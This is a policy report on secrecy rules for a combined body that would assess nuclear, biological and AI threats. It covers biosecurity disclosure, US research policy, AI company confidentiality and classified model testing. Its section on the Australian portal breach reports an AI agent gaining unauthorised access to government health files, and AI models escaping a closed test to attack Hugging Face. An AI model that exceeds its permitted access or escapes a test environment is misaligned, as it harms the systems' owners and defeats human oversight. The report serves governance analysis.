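Several experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours object to this. One said a small number of people had used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in the field, and that where the expert could check their reasoning, they made too many errors to deserve that much trust. The expert suspected that their accounts of how an attack might happen contained severe mistakes, but could not find or challenge them without seeing the accounts. Another found it surprisingly hard, on entering the field, to learn what problem people were trying to solve. A junior researcher in that position can only defer to senior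 colleagues, so wide agreement with an assessment is weak evidence that it is right.

Another expert complained that governments give the companies that screen DNA orders only some of the sequences that officials consider dangerous. Screeners may therefore not recognise a dangerous order.

Others in the same group were more worried about disclosure. One wanted to publicise dangers only when there was no other way to reach the people who had to act, arguing that knowing something is possible can be the most dangerous part. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, offers some support for this by citing Ayman al-Zawahiri, who started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical literature when he was al-Qaeda's deputy leader. The programme never led to the large-scale attack he wanted. An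 expert who favoured openness drew the opposite lesson from such failures. Most such projects are slow, expensive and likely to end in arrest, and this expert thought a realistic account would deter people, while exotic stories of home-made plagues attract them.

80,000 Hours chose interviewees it considered trustworthy and kept them anonymous, so the interviews cannot show how common each opinion is. They show that experienced people disagree about the basic effect of publicity on attackers, and there is little evidence to settle the disagreement. The complaint about deference is easier to assess. The botulinum case is an example, because a mistaken claim survived while few people could test it.

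One interviewee also pointed out that governments often avoid accusing another country of having a biological weapons programme because they want to keep working with it, not because the information is dangerous. In a combined body, a member could describe this silence as caution about an information hazard, and the other members would have no easy way to tell the difference.

RAND's paper proposes a process meant to make these decisions depend less on personal judgement. Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the scores place a project in a risk category. Most work proceeds freely. Riskier work may go ahead without publication of its methods or data, and the most dangerous projects may stop. Researchers repeat the assessment during the project and at the end, and an independent group can review their answers. But the process begins with researchers'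 own view of whether their work will produce an information hazard, and those who answer "no" can skip most of the first form. Scoring also does not make the underlying guesses more accurate. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

### US policy after the May 2025 order

The H5N1 dispute led the US government to look for dangerous research before it led to a paper. From 2012 the government issued policies on dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research whose results could be misused to do serious harm with little or no modification. The 2014 version applied only to seven types of experiment on a short list of organisms, and Lewis and colleagues noted that hazardous work outside those limits was easy to imagine. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers later acknowledged that such policies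 caught only a small fraction of relevant research. The government has seldom consulted the board.

In May 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research and related earlier guidance.

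The new policy drops the list of organisms and covers research on any biological agent. It prohibits federal funding for research that is intended to achieve, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that could only "potentially" produce such an outcome may be funded only if a new independent review body first finds that it falls outside the prohibited category. The policy also prohibits funding for research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern.

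Mondaq's legal summary, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, says the distinction between a substantial risk and a mere potential is critical. The policy describes potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts, without giving a number. Two laboratories reading an old-style list will usually reach the same answer, although the list can miss a dangerous experiment. They may disagree when applying the new definitions, and a researcher who applies them incorrectly can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

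The policy restricts publication much less than experiments. Journals "should consider" special procedures for this research, and editors "could consider" stricter review. Authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks, and funders can require steps to limit information risks as a condition of the grant. There is no general power to stop a paper. However, harmful consequences, as the policy defines them, "could include an information hazard", so officials might refuse federal funding for an experiment because of what people would learn from it.

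Privately funded research remains a large gap. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must report annually on risky work funded from other sources, and agencies will treat the reports as proprietary business information where appropriate. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The U.S. Government policy says that closing the gap would require legislation. The annual reports would be among the most useful records in the country for a combined body, but they would be subject to both security and commercial restrictions.

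The timetable is unclear too. One section gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, until mid-January 2027, and another gives them 120 days, until mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the guidance and the review system exist. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the policy's effective date and reports warnings from infectious-disease experts that the policy could weaken preparation for outbreaks. These warnings extend the earlier H5N1 argument about surveillance to the question of whether the research should happen at all.

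Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves an entity of concern. A project to make a biological agent designed on a computer is covered, but developing the design software generally is not. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argue, in an article summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, that dual-use policies should reflect the risks from AI while acknowledging the benefits of modifying viruses.

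### Grading biological data by risk

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), from early 2026, proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for data controls.

| Level | What the data could teach a model |
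|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below. This is the vast majority of biological data, and it stays unrestricted |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, persist or avoid detection |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment |
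| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

Controls become stricter as the level rises. The rules would apply to newly created data, since nobody can withdraw what is already public. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a page for a podcast interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, gives an estimate that about 1 percent of data would face restrictions. Fordham University's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons* compares the plan to existing rules that protect the privacy of people whose genetic data is used in research.

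The evidence that data matters comes from two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2. Their developers left certain viral data out of the training sets, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers who also co-wrote the proposal gave Evo 2 data on human-infecting viruses, its predictions about them improved. These results support the idea that withholding data can limit a model, but they measure prediction on a computer, and making a working pathogen takes more than that.

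The weakest point in Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal, as they acknowledge, is the assumption that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question. This assumption is why they treat data on how a virus behaves as more dangerous than its sequence alone. Some models already predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce from sequences alone. If models generalise well enough from data at the lower levels, restricting the upper levels will achieve much less, and Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels would then need revision.

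Support for the idea is broad but less specific than some coverage implied. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The authors themselves say the group endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, which does not commit the researchers to these five levels. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed the proposals as growing support for managed access, which her organisation had long advocated.

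The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that data can meet the usual standards for being easy to find and reuse while access controls remain in place. This offers some reassurance to any scientists who fear that controlled data will be badly organised and hard to use.

The most serious difficulty concerns outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a friendly reply from the University of Virginia, tests this exemption against the events of January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers were using the results. Much of that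 work would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4, and a panel of experts would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how large the outbreak would become.

The reply is presented as a problem of implementation, not a reason to reject the plan. That may be too generous to the plan, because a delay of a few weeks in early 2020 would have been very harmful. A rule that automatically opened the data when a new human disease appeared, and closed it again if the alarm proved false, would avoid waiting for a panel. But data released during that period could not be taken back, and anyone who wanted it would know when to look.

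Grading records one at a time also leaves the risk that someone will combine them. In a memo on US federal biological data, Judd (2026) warns that records with little risk on their own can together reveal a pathogen's characteristics. Judd also thinks that a large collection without graded access would give attackers a single target. A combined body would deliberately assemble a large collection of such records.

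For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose secure computing environments like those that already hold health records in England. Approved researchers would run their code inside the environment and take out only results that had been checked. A model trained there on the most hazardous material would also have to stay there, because its weights might contain what it had learned. The restriction on laboratory data would then extend to the AI model's weights, even if the company that built the model wanted to release them.

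## AI information: company confidentiality and government classification

A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training an AI model has reason to guard the weights even if no law requires it. Until recently, most undisclosed information about the leading models was secret by the owners' choice, and they could publish it if they changed their minds. In June 2026, the US government also began keeping some information secret about how it tests models and what it finds, and companies cannot release that information.

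### What the companies hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters and monitoring. An assessor would therefore want to know how well the company protects the weights, but the company has good reason to keep that confidential.

Firms also say little about how they trained a model, because a rival that knew the data and methods could skip much expensive trial and error. Publishers and authors have sued several AI firms for copying their work, which gives the firms a legal reason to be vague about data. Assessors want these details because training data affects what a model can do, as the experiments on Evo 2 and viral sequences suggest. The cost of training also helps them estimate how soon someone else could build an equivalent.

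Firms usually publish a selection of test results when they launch a model. They may not publish any results for models that never leave the company. If the published results don't mention a dangerous capability, an outsider cannot tell whether testers found it and left it out or never looked for it.

Companies are often the first to learn that someone has broken into their systems or that a model has done something nobody authorised. These incidents are valuable to an assessor because they show what happens outside laboratory tests. But *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, warns that telling the government about internal vulnerabilities could expose a company to regulators, lawsuits and reputational damage.

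User conversations are the closest thing an AI company has to intelligence on threat actors, since they can show who is asking for dangerous help and how far they have got. If someone spreads their questions across three companies' services, each company sees only some of them. The companies have promised their users privacy, and many countries' privacy laws require them to keep that promise, so a company's consent may not be enough to let a combined institution read the conversations.

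### How disclosure can destroy a trade secret

The legal definition of a trade secret is much the same in most of the world. The World Trade Organization's 1994 TRIPS agreement requires members to protect information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and a European directive, both from 2016, use similar tests. Trade secrets do not have to be registered, and their protection has no expiry date.

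Trade secret law protects only against people who obtain or use the secret improperly, so a competitor is free to work out the same training method independently. If someone publishes the secret, the owner can sue whoever leaked it, but competitors will still know it, and the leaker is unlikely to have enough money to cover the loss.

A company does not normally lose trade secret protection by giving information to a government in confidence. However, the company must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and if it shares the information without conditions, it may later struggle to convince a court that it was a secret. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to insist on a nondisclosure agreement even when they have no objection to the recipient.

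In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court considered when the government must compensate a company for disclosing its secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on pesticides. The Court held that the data was property, and that disclosing it to people with no duty of confidence would destroy that property. The government would have to pay compensation for disclosing data that Monsanto had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. It would owe nothing if the law had already warned that the agency might disclose the data, because Monsanto had accepted that risk in exchange for permission to sell its products.

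A combined body could copy the second arrangement by publishing its disclosure rules before it accepts any data. But Monsanto needed the agency's permission to sell pesticides, whereas an AI firm would need nothing from a combined body and could decline the terms. Promising compensation would also be difficult, because international organisations are usually immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a firm might be unable to sue anyone if its secret leaked.

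The limits of the Defend Trade Secrets Act would be a further obstacle for an employee who wanted to warn the body. The Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a "Federal, State, or local government official" to report a suspected violation of law. An official of an international institution is not one of these, and many of the dangers a threat assessment covers involve no violation of law.

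### A copy of the weights is the capability

Someone who steals a laboratory manual must still be able to understand it, find the equipment and practise, whereas a stolen model already contains the skill and can be used by anyone who has suitable computers and can operate them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The copy works as well as the original, which may have taken months and a large data centre to train.

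A thief who copies one of the largest AI models needs expensive hardware to run it at a useful speed, and the copy becomes outdated as the owner builds better models. A written account of the training method might be more useful to a well-funded rival, because it could also help the rival build the next model. But a model that can already help someone cause a particular kind of harm remains just as useful for that purpose after its successor appears.

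Redaction mostly fails with a model's weights because nobody can read them to find the sensitive part. Recalling the file is pointless if the recipient has copied it.

Assessors need to query a model, preferably a version that does not refuse to answer, but they seldom need to keep a copy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, already works in a similar way. Its parent institute, NIST, reported in a May 2026 notice, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models.

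Where a model is tested determines whose secrets are at risk. If evaluators run the test on the company's computers, the company can see their questions, and a good question about nuclear weapons may be classified. If the company puts the model on a government computer, it has to trust officials with the weights. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, which suits an American company and its own government better than it would suit an institution with foreign staff.

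### Laws that make firms disclose

Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report some of this information. Each law defines which models it covers partly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Latham & Watkins gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the two states, so the EU rules can apply to a model trained with a tenth as much computation.

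| Law | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What firms may leave out of public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safety measures |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
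| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same as California |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each such model and publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign, but the duties in the Act apply to every developer it covers. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model and to source code.

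Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, secure it, and delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule makes sense for a regulator checking one product, but a combined body would want to keep old data so it could compare this year's models with those of three years ago.

Under the same article, the Commission and EU governments may exchange confidential information with regulators in non-EU countries, provided an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. The provision mentions "regulatory authorities of third countries" but not international organisations. A multilateral agreement could perhaps let the regulators of a combined body's member states each receive the data, but the body's own staff would then depend on what those regulators pass on.

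California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Assessors could not easily get those summaries elsewhere, since the public may not know the models exist. A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they normally could not tell from a corporate report.

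AI incident reports submitted to California are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may pass them to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, and will publish an anonymised summary each year. The reporting law does not provide for sending reports abroad. Its definition of an incident is also narrow, covering the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a hostile state obtained a company's best model through theft, the company might have no duty to report it until someone was hurt.

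### The Australian portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health data portal. The portal served Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

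Between 85 and 114 days passed from the breach to the announcement, depending on the day in June. OpenAI kept the news from Australia for at most that long, because the interval also includes any time the company took to notice what its agent had done and any time the government waited before announcing it.

While only a company knows about such a breach, the portal's managers cannot close the gap or check which other files someone has read, and other governments cannot look for the same behaviour on their own sites. An assessor who asked in July whether AI agents had broken into any public agency would have received the wrong answer from everyone except OpenAI. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes the breach as one of the first known cases of its kind, but there may be others that have not been disclosed.

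A company can have good reasons to delay disclosure. It may need time to find out what happened, and a public warning about an unrepaired flaw can help attackers find it. Security researchers reduce that risk by telling the system's owner privately first and the public later. A private warning to the Australian government would have carried little of that risk. It would have embarrassed OpenAI and possibly caused legal trouble, which are commercial reasons for silence.

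None of the disclosure laws would clearly have solved this problem. California's definition of a reportable incident probably excludes a break-in that injured nobody. New York's law was not yet in force. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the report goes to Brussels. A developer could meet every deadline in the table without telling the foreign agency whose files its agent had opened.

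Some victims can find out about an attack themselves. In July, OpenAI models escaped a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July in its own analysis, according to *SCOOP*, Mitchell's (2026) report for the Daily Signal. Hugging Face is a technology company with the staff to do this, and outside reviewers later examined the incident too. A health department with older systems may depend entirely on the developer to notify it.

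American officials have since moved towards compulsory reporting. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the president's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. Eight days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was still discussing how a reporting process would work. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* says the task force was considering mandatory reporting, with recommendations due 120 days after its creation on 4 October, or about 1 February 2027. The 9 October announcement therefore seems to have been a statement of intent.

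### The classified benchmark and the 30 days

The US government's secrecy about AI testing is based largely on Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires officials to set a threshold on a classified cyber benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US military networks, decides which models have crossed the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models".

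Under the voluntary procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. The terms of the government's 30 days of access must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and officials together choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early. Latham & Watkins point out that the 30 days come before release to these partners, so officials may see a model well over a month before the public does.

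Companies wanted the period kept short because they earn nothing from a model until it is released. Washington Technology reports that the president postponed signing an earlier version of the order after industry complained of overregulation. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials had wanted the draft's 90-day period cut to 14 days.

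Officials have a strong case for classifying the benchmark, because a list of the hardest attacks testers could think of would help attackers. Secrecy also keeps the test accurate, since developers who have seen the questions may train on them, even by accident, and then the score no longer measures ability. The case for classifying the threshold is weaker. Publishing it might show adversaries what worries the NSA, but if it is secret, developers cannot tell from public documents whether the rules apply to them.

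Under the order, officials will share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn everything the government has concluded about its own model. In the memorandum *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to plan for staff with security clearances. That will be awkward for laboratories with many foreign researchers, since US clearances normally go only to citizens. The people who know a model best might then be unable to read the government's findings about it.

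The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. Even if the US government agreed to share the benchmark with a combined body, that body could not use it to assess whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or a nuclear weapon.

Sources disagree about how voluntary the procedure is. The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Levi and colleagues expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but think those companies could be at a disadvantage when the government awards contracts and selects trusted partners.

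The government had also shown it could use stronger measures. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company on security before they became available again (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Fortune). A developer deciding whether to volunteer would have remembered this, whatever the order said about permits.

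### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had been the main public source of government findings on AI models. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. The report, which Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies internally.

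The same people said the White House had told CAISI to remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's May notice, which fits that description, named CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing, a role the June order largely gave to security agencies.

The report describes a contest for control alongside the stated concern about national security. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, objected for a different reason, warning that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the industry. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the silence protects secrets and how much results from the contest between offices.

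The halt lasted longer than the 60 days officials had to implement the order. On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the unit, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

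Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Both could be true. Publishing an assessment at least lets outside experts check its method, whereas someone who suspects political interference in an unpublished one cannot confirm it.

### The framework that the White House withheld

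On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but declined to say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Among the affected firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and officials reviewed it on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. But two of Mitchell's sources said some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how it would work.

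Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and ongoing changes to the document. The second reason is hard to accept for rules that companies were already supposed to follow, since governments routinely publish rules and amend them later. Critics across the political spectrum objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the public cannot read a framework that shapes access to the most advanced models.

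Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme works. His distinction is useful beyond this case. An attacker could learn something from the test questions, but it is much less clear what they would learn from the rules on how long officials keep a model, who chooses the partners and how a company can appeal.

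The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law on access to government records, and sued on 1 September. In the group's own account of the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that the group wanted a court order for the unclassified material by the end of September.

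The first release came quickly. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes it as 132 pages from the White House science office, nearly all of them redacted. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme and the terms of a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

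On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site that examined the government's letter and index, counts 30 records with a total of 60 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government claimed that it was exempt as national security information, under a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and as privileged communication.
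- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, was the government's only record on its legal authority. It claimed privilege.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model. Here the government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

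The claim that the framework is exempt on national security grounds is surprising, given the official's remark in August. The exemption covers only properly classified information, so either someone classified the document after that remark, the official was speaking loosely, or the claim is weak. The letter warned of "grave damage" to national security, which is close to the test for top secret material. If a seven-page procedure is that sensitive, it is odd that officials went through it at a meeting with many companies.

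Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that final agency decisions are "textbook public records". He is right that the protection for internal deliberations generally ends once an agency adopts a policy. But the government also claimed a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. A court would have to decide whether that privilege still applies after officials have discussed the contents with outsiders.

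The partner messages, like an unreleased model's cyber score, are secret for both commercial and security reasons. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. Publishing the names would do the companies some commercial harm by revealing their customers to competitors, and it would show a hostile state which organisations hold an unreleased model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

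Congress may get further than the courts. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act do not allow agencies to withhold information from Congress, although a president can still claim executive privilege. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, including of AI companies, and that there is disagreement over whether a special panel on AI should lead the work. Even if the new majority obtains the framework, members could read it but might not be free to publish it.

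### American testers first

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused the records request. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

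A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. The official also said the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Giving partners the models later makes some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software gives whoever has it first a chance to repair their own systems or attack someone else's, and each additional holder is another place from which it could leak.

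UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which is consistent with such a policy only if American testers saw the model first. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said his staff could still test models that represented the industry's main advances.

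How much harm the policy does depends on how long the American review takes and whether Britain receives the results. If Britain received them after two weeks, they might save it some work. If the delay were longer and the results were withheld, an allied government would have to defend its hospitals and banks against a model it had not been allowed to examine. The delay would also waste the expertise of CAISI's British counterpart. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its counterpart's, although the NSA has its own resources.

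On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision, and Reuters repeated the claim without confirmation from the White House or the companies. If the report is accurate, the restriction lasted less than three weeks after it became public. The administration had imposed it through a request, without publishing a rule, and reportedly withdrew it the same way, so a foreign tester had no text to consult and no procedure for appeal. UK AISI belongs to one of America's closest allies and had agreements with both companies. A combined body with Chinese or Russian members would need cooperation from the same companies and permission from the same officials.

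## What happens when all three are put in one threat assessment

The table compares the rules that would apply to a combined body's material, using US law where countries differ.

| | Nuclear weapons data | Biological research | AI company information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Secret from creation | Open | The owner's choice |
| Who decides | Congress defined the category, and the Energy Department applies it | Researchers, within limits set by funders, universities, journals and export officials | The company, except where a law makes it report |
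| Who can waive secrecy | The Energy Department, in some cases jointly with another agency | Whoever imposed the restriction | The company |
| How long it lasts | Until officials declassify the data, with no automatic date | No general term | As long as the information stays secret, valuable and reasonably protected |
| Penalty for breach | Up to life in prison | Usually none for publishing, but up to five years without federal life-science funding for breaking the research policy | Up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if it benefits a foreign entity |

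The last column leaves out the results of classified government tests, which follow government classification rules.

The nuclear penalty could apply to the body's own staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, the life sentence is for people who pass on the data intending to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". Someone who passes it on with only reason to believe it will be used in either way faces up to ten years. The wording is not limited to hostile nations, so an American expert who showed nuclear data to a friendly member state without authorisation might risk prosecution, even if she only wanted to prevent an attack.

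For companies, the fine can matter more than the prison term. Under the U.S. Code's *Theft of trade secrets*, a court can fine an organisation up to $5 million or three times what the secret was worth to it, whichever is greater, including the research costs it avoided. If stealing a model saved a company a hypothetical $300 million in training costs, the maximum fine would be at least $900 million. The longer prison term in the table, for theft that benefits a foreign entity, comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

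Biology has no comparable punishment for the author of a dangerous paper. According to Mondaq, institutions could also face claims under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, but those claims would be about what they certify about their research.

### A report that at most two members can read

Suppose the combined body has 40 member states and 6 member firms, so there are 46 possible readers. All numbers in this example are invented. One of the firms has trained a model but not yet released it. In its report, the body assesses whether the model makes a nuclear or biological attack more likely.

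The nuclear annex compares the model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons. The biological annex explains which obstacles have stopped attackers and whether the model removes any of them. The company annex covers test results, training data and the security of the weights.

Two states may read the nuclear annex, and 25 members may read the biological one. Only the company itself and four governments that have agreements with it may read the company annex.

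If an editor merges the annexes into one continuous text, a reader needs permission for every part. With *N*, *B* and *C* for the groups allowed to read the nuclear, biological and company annexes, the number of people in all three groups cannot exceed the size of the smallest:

|*N* ∩ *B* ∩ *C*| ≤ min(2, 25, 5) = 2

The report can have at most two readers. If only one of the two nuclear states has an agreement with the firm, it has at most one, and if neither does, it has none. If the body drew its lists at random from the 46 members, the average number of readers would be 2 × 25/46 × 5/46, or about 0.12. Real lists would probably overlap more, since a state with nuclear weapons is also likely to have advanced laboratories and contacts with AI firms.

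The firm could not read the report on its own model because the firm is not on the nuclear list. Opening the biological annex to all 46 members would add no readers beyond those two. Only a longer nuclear list could add more, and the body has less power to change that list than the others.

### The strictest label and the shortest list

Computer scientists worked out the general rule while trying to stop programs from leaking files. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) gave every item a security class. When a program computes a result from two items, the result gets the least strict class that is at least as strict as both. In a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, for example, a mixture of medical and financial information may go only into files approved for both kinds.

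A weaker rule would be easy to cheat. Suppose people may see the sum of two secret numbers but not the first number. Someone could set the second number to zero, and the sum would reveal the first. A combined body would have the same problem if it labelled its merged reports less strictly than its nuclear annexes, because a merged report with an empty biological part would be a nuclear annex with a looser label.

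Government labels usually have a level, such as secret, and one or more compartments, which are categories that need separate permission. *Examples of Lattices*, an article from the NSA's journal, gives a formula for combining labels, in which the result has the higher level and every compartment. Each additional compartment excludes everyone without permission for it, so only people who could read all the source assessments can read the combined one.

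*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) states the rule for combined data in terms of owners and readers. If one owner allows readers 1 and 2, and another allows readers 2 and 3, only reader 2 may see a result based on both owners' data. Both remain owners of the result, and each can relax only its own restriction.

American intelligence agencies have much the same written rule. Under the marking manual that ODNI (2021) released after a records request, a document takes the highest classification among its paragraphs, and only countries approved for every paragraph may receive it. If one paragraph may go only to Britain and another only to Japan, no foreign country may receive the whole document. The same is true if even one paragraph contains information from a foreign government that has forbidden the United States to share it further.

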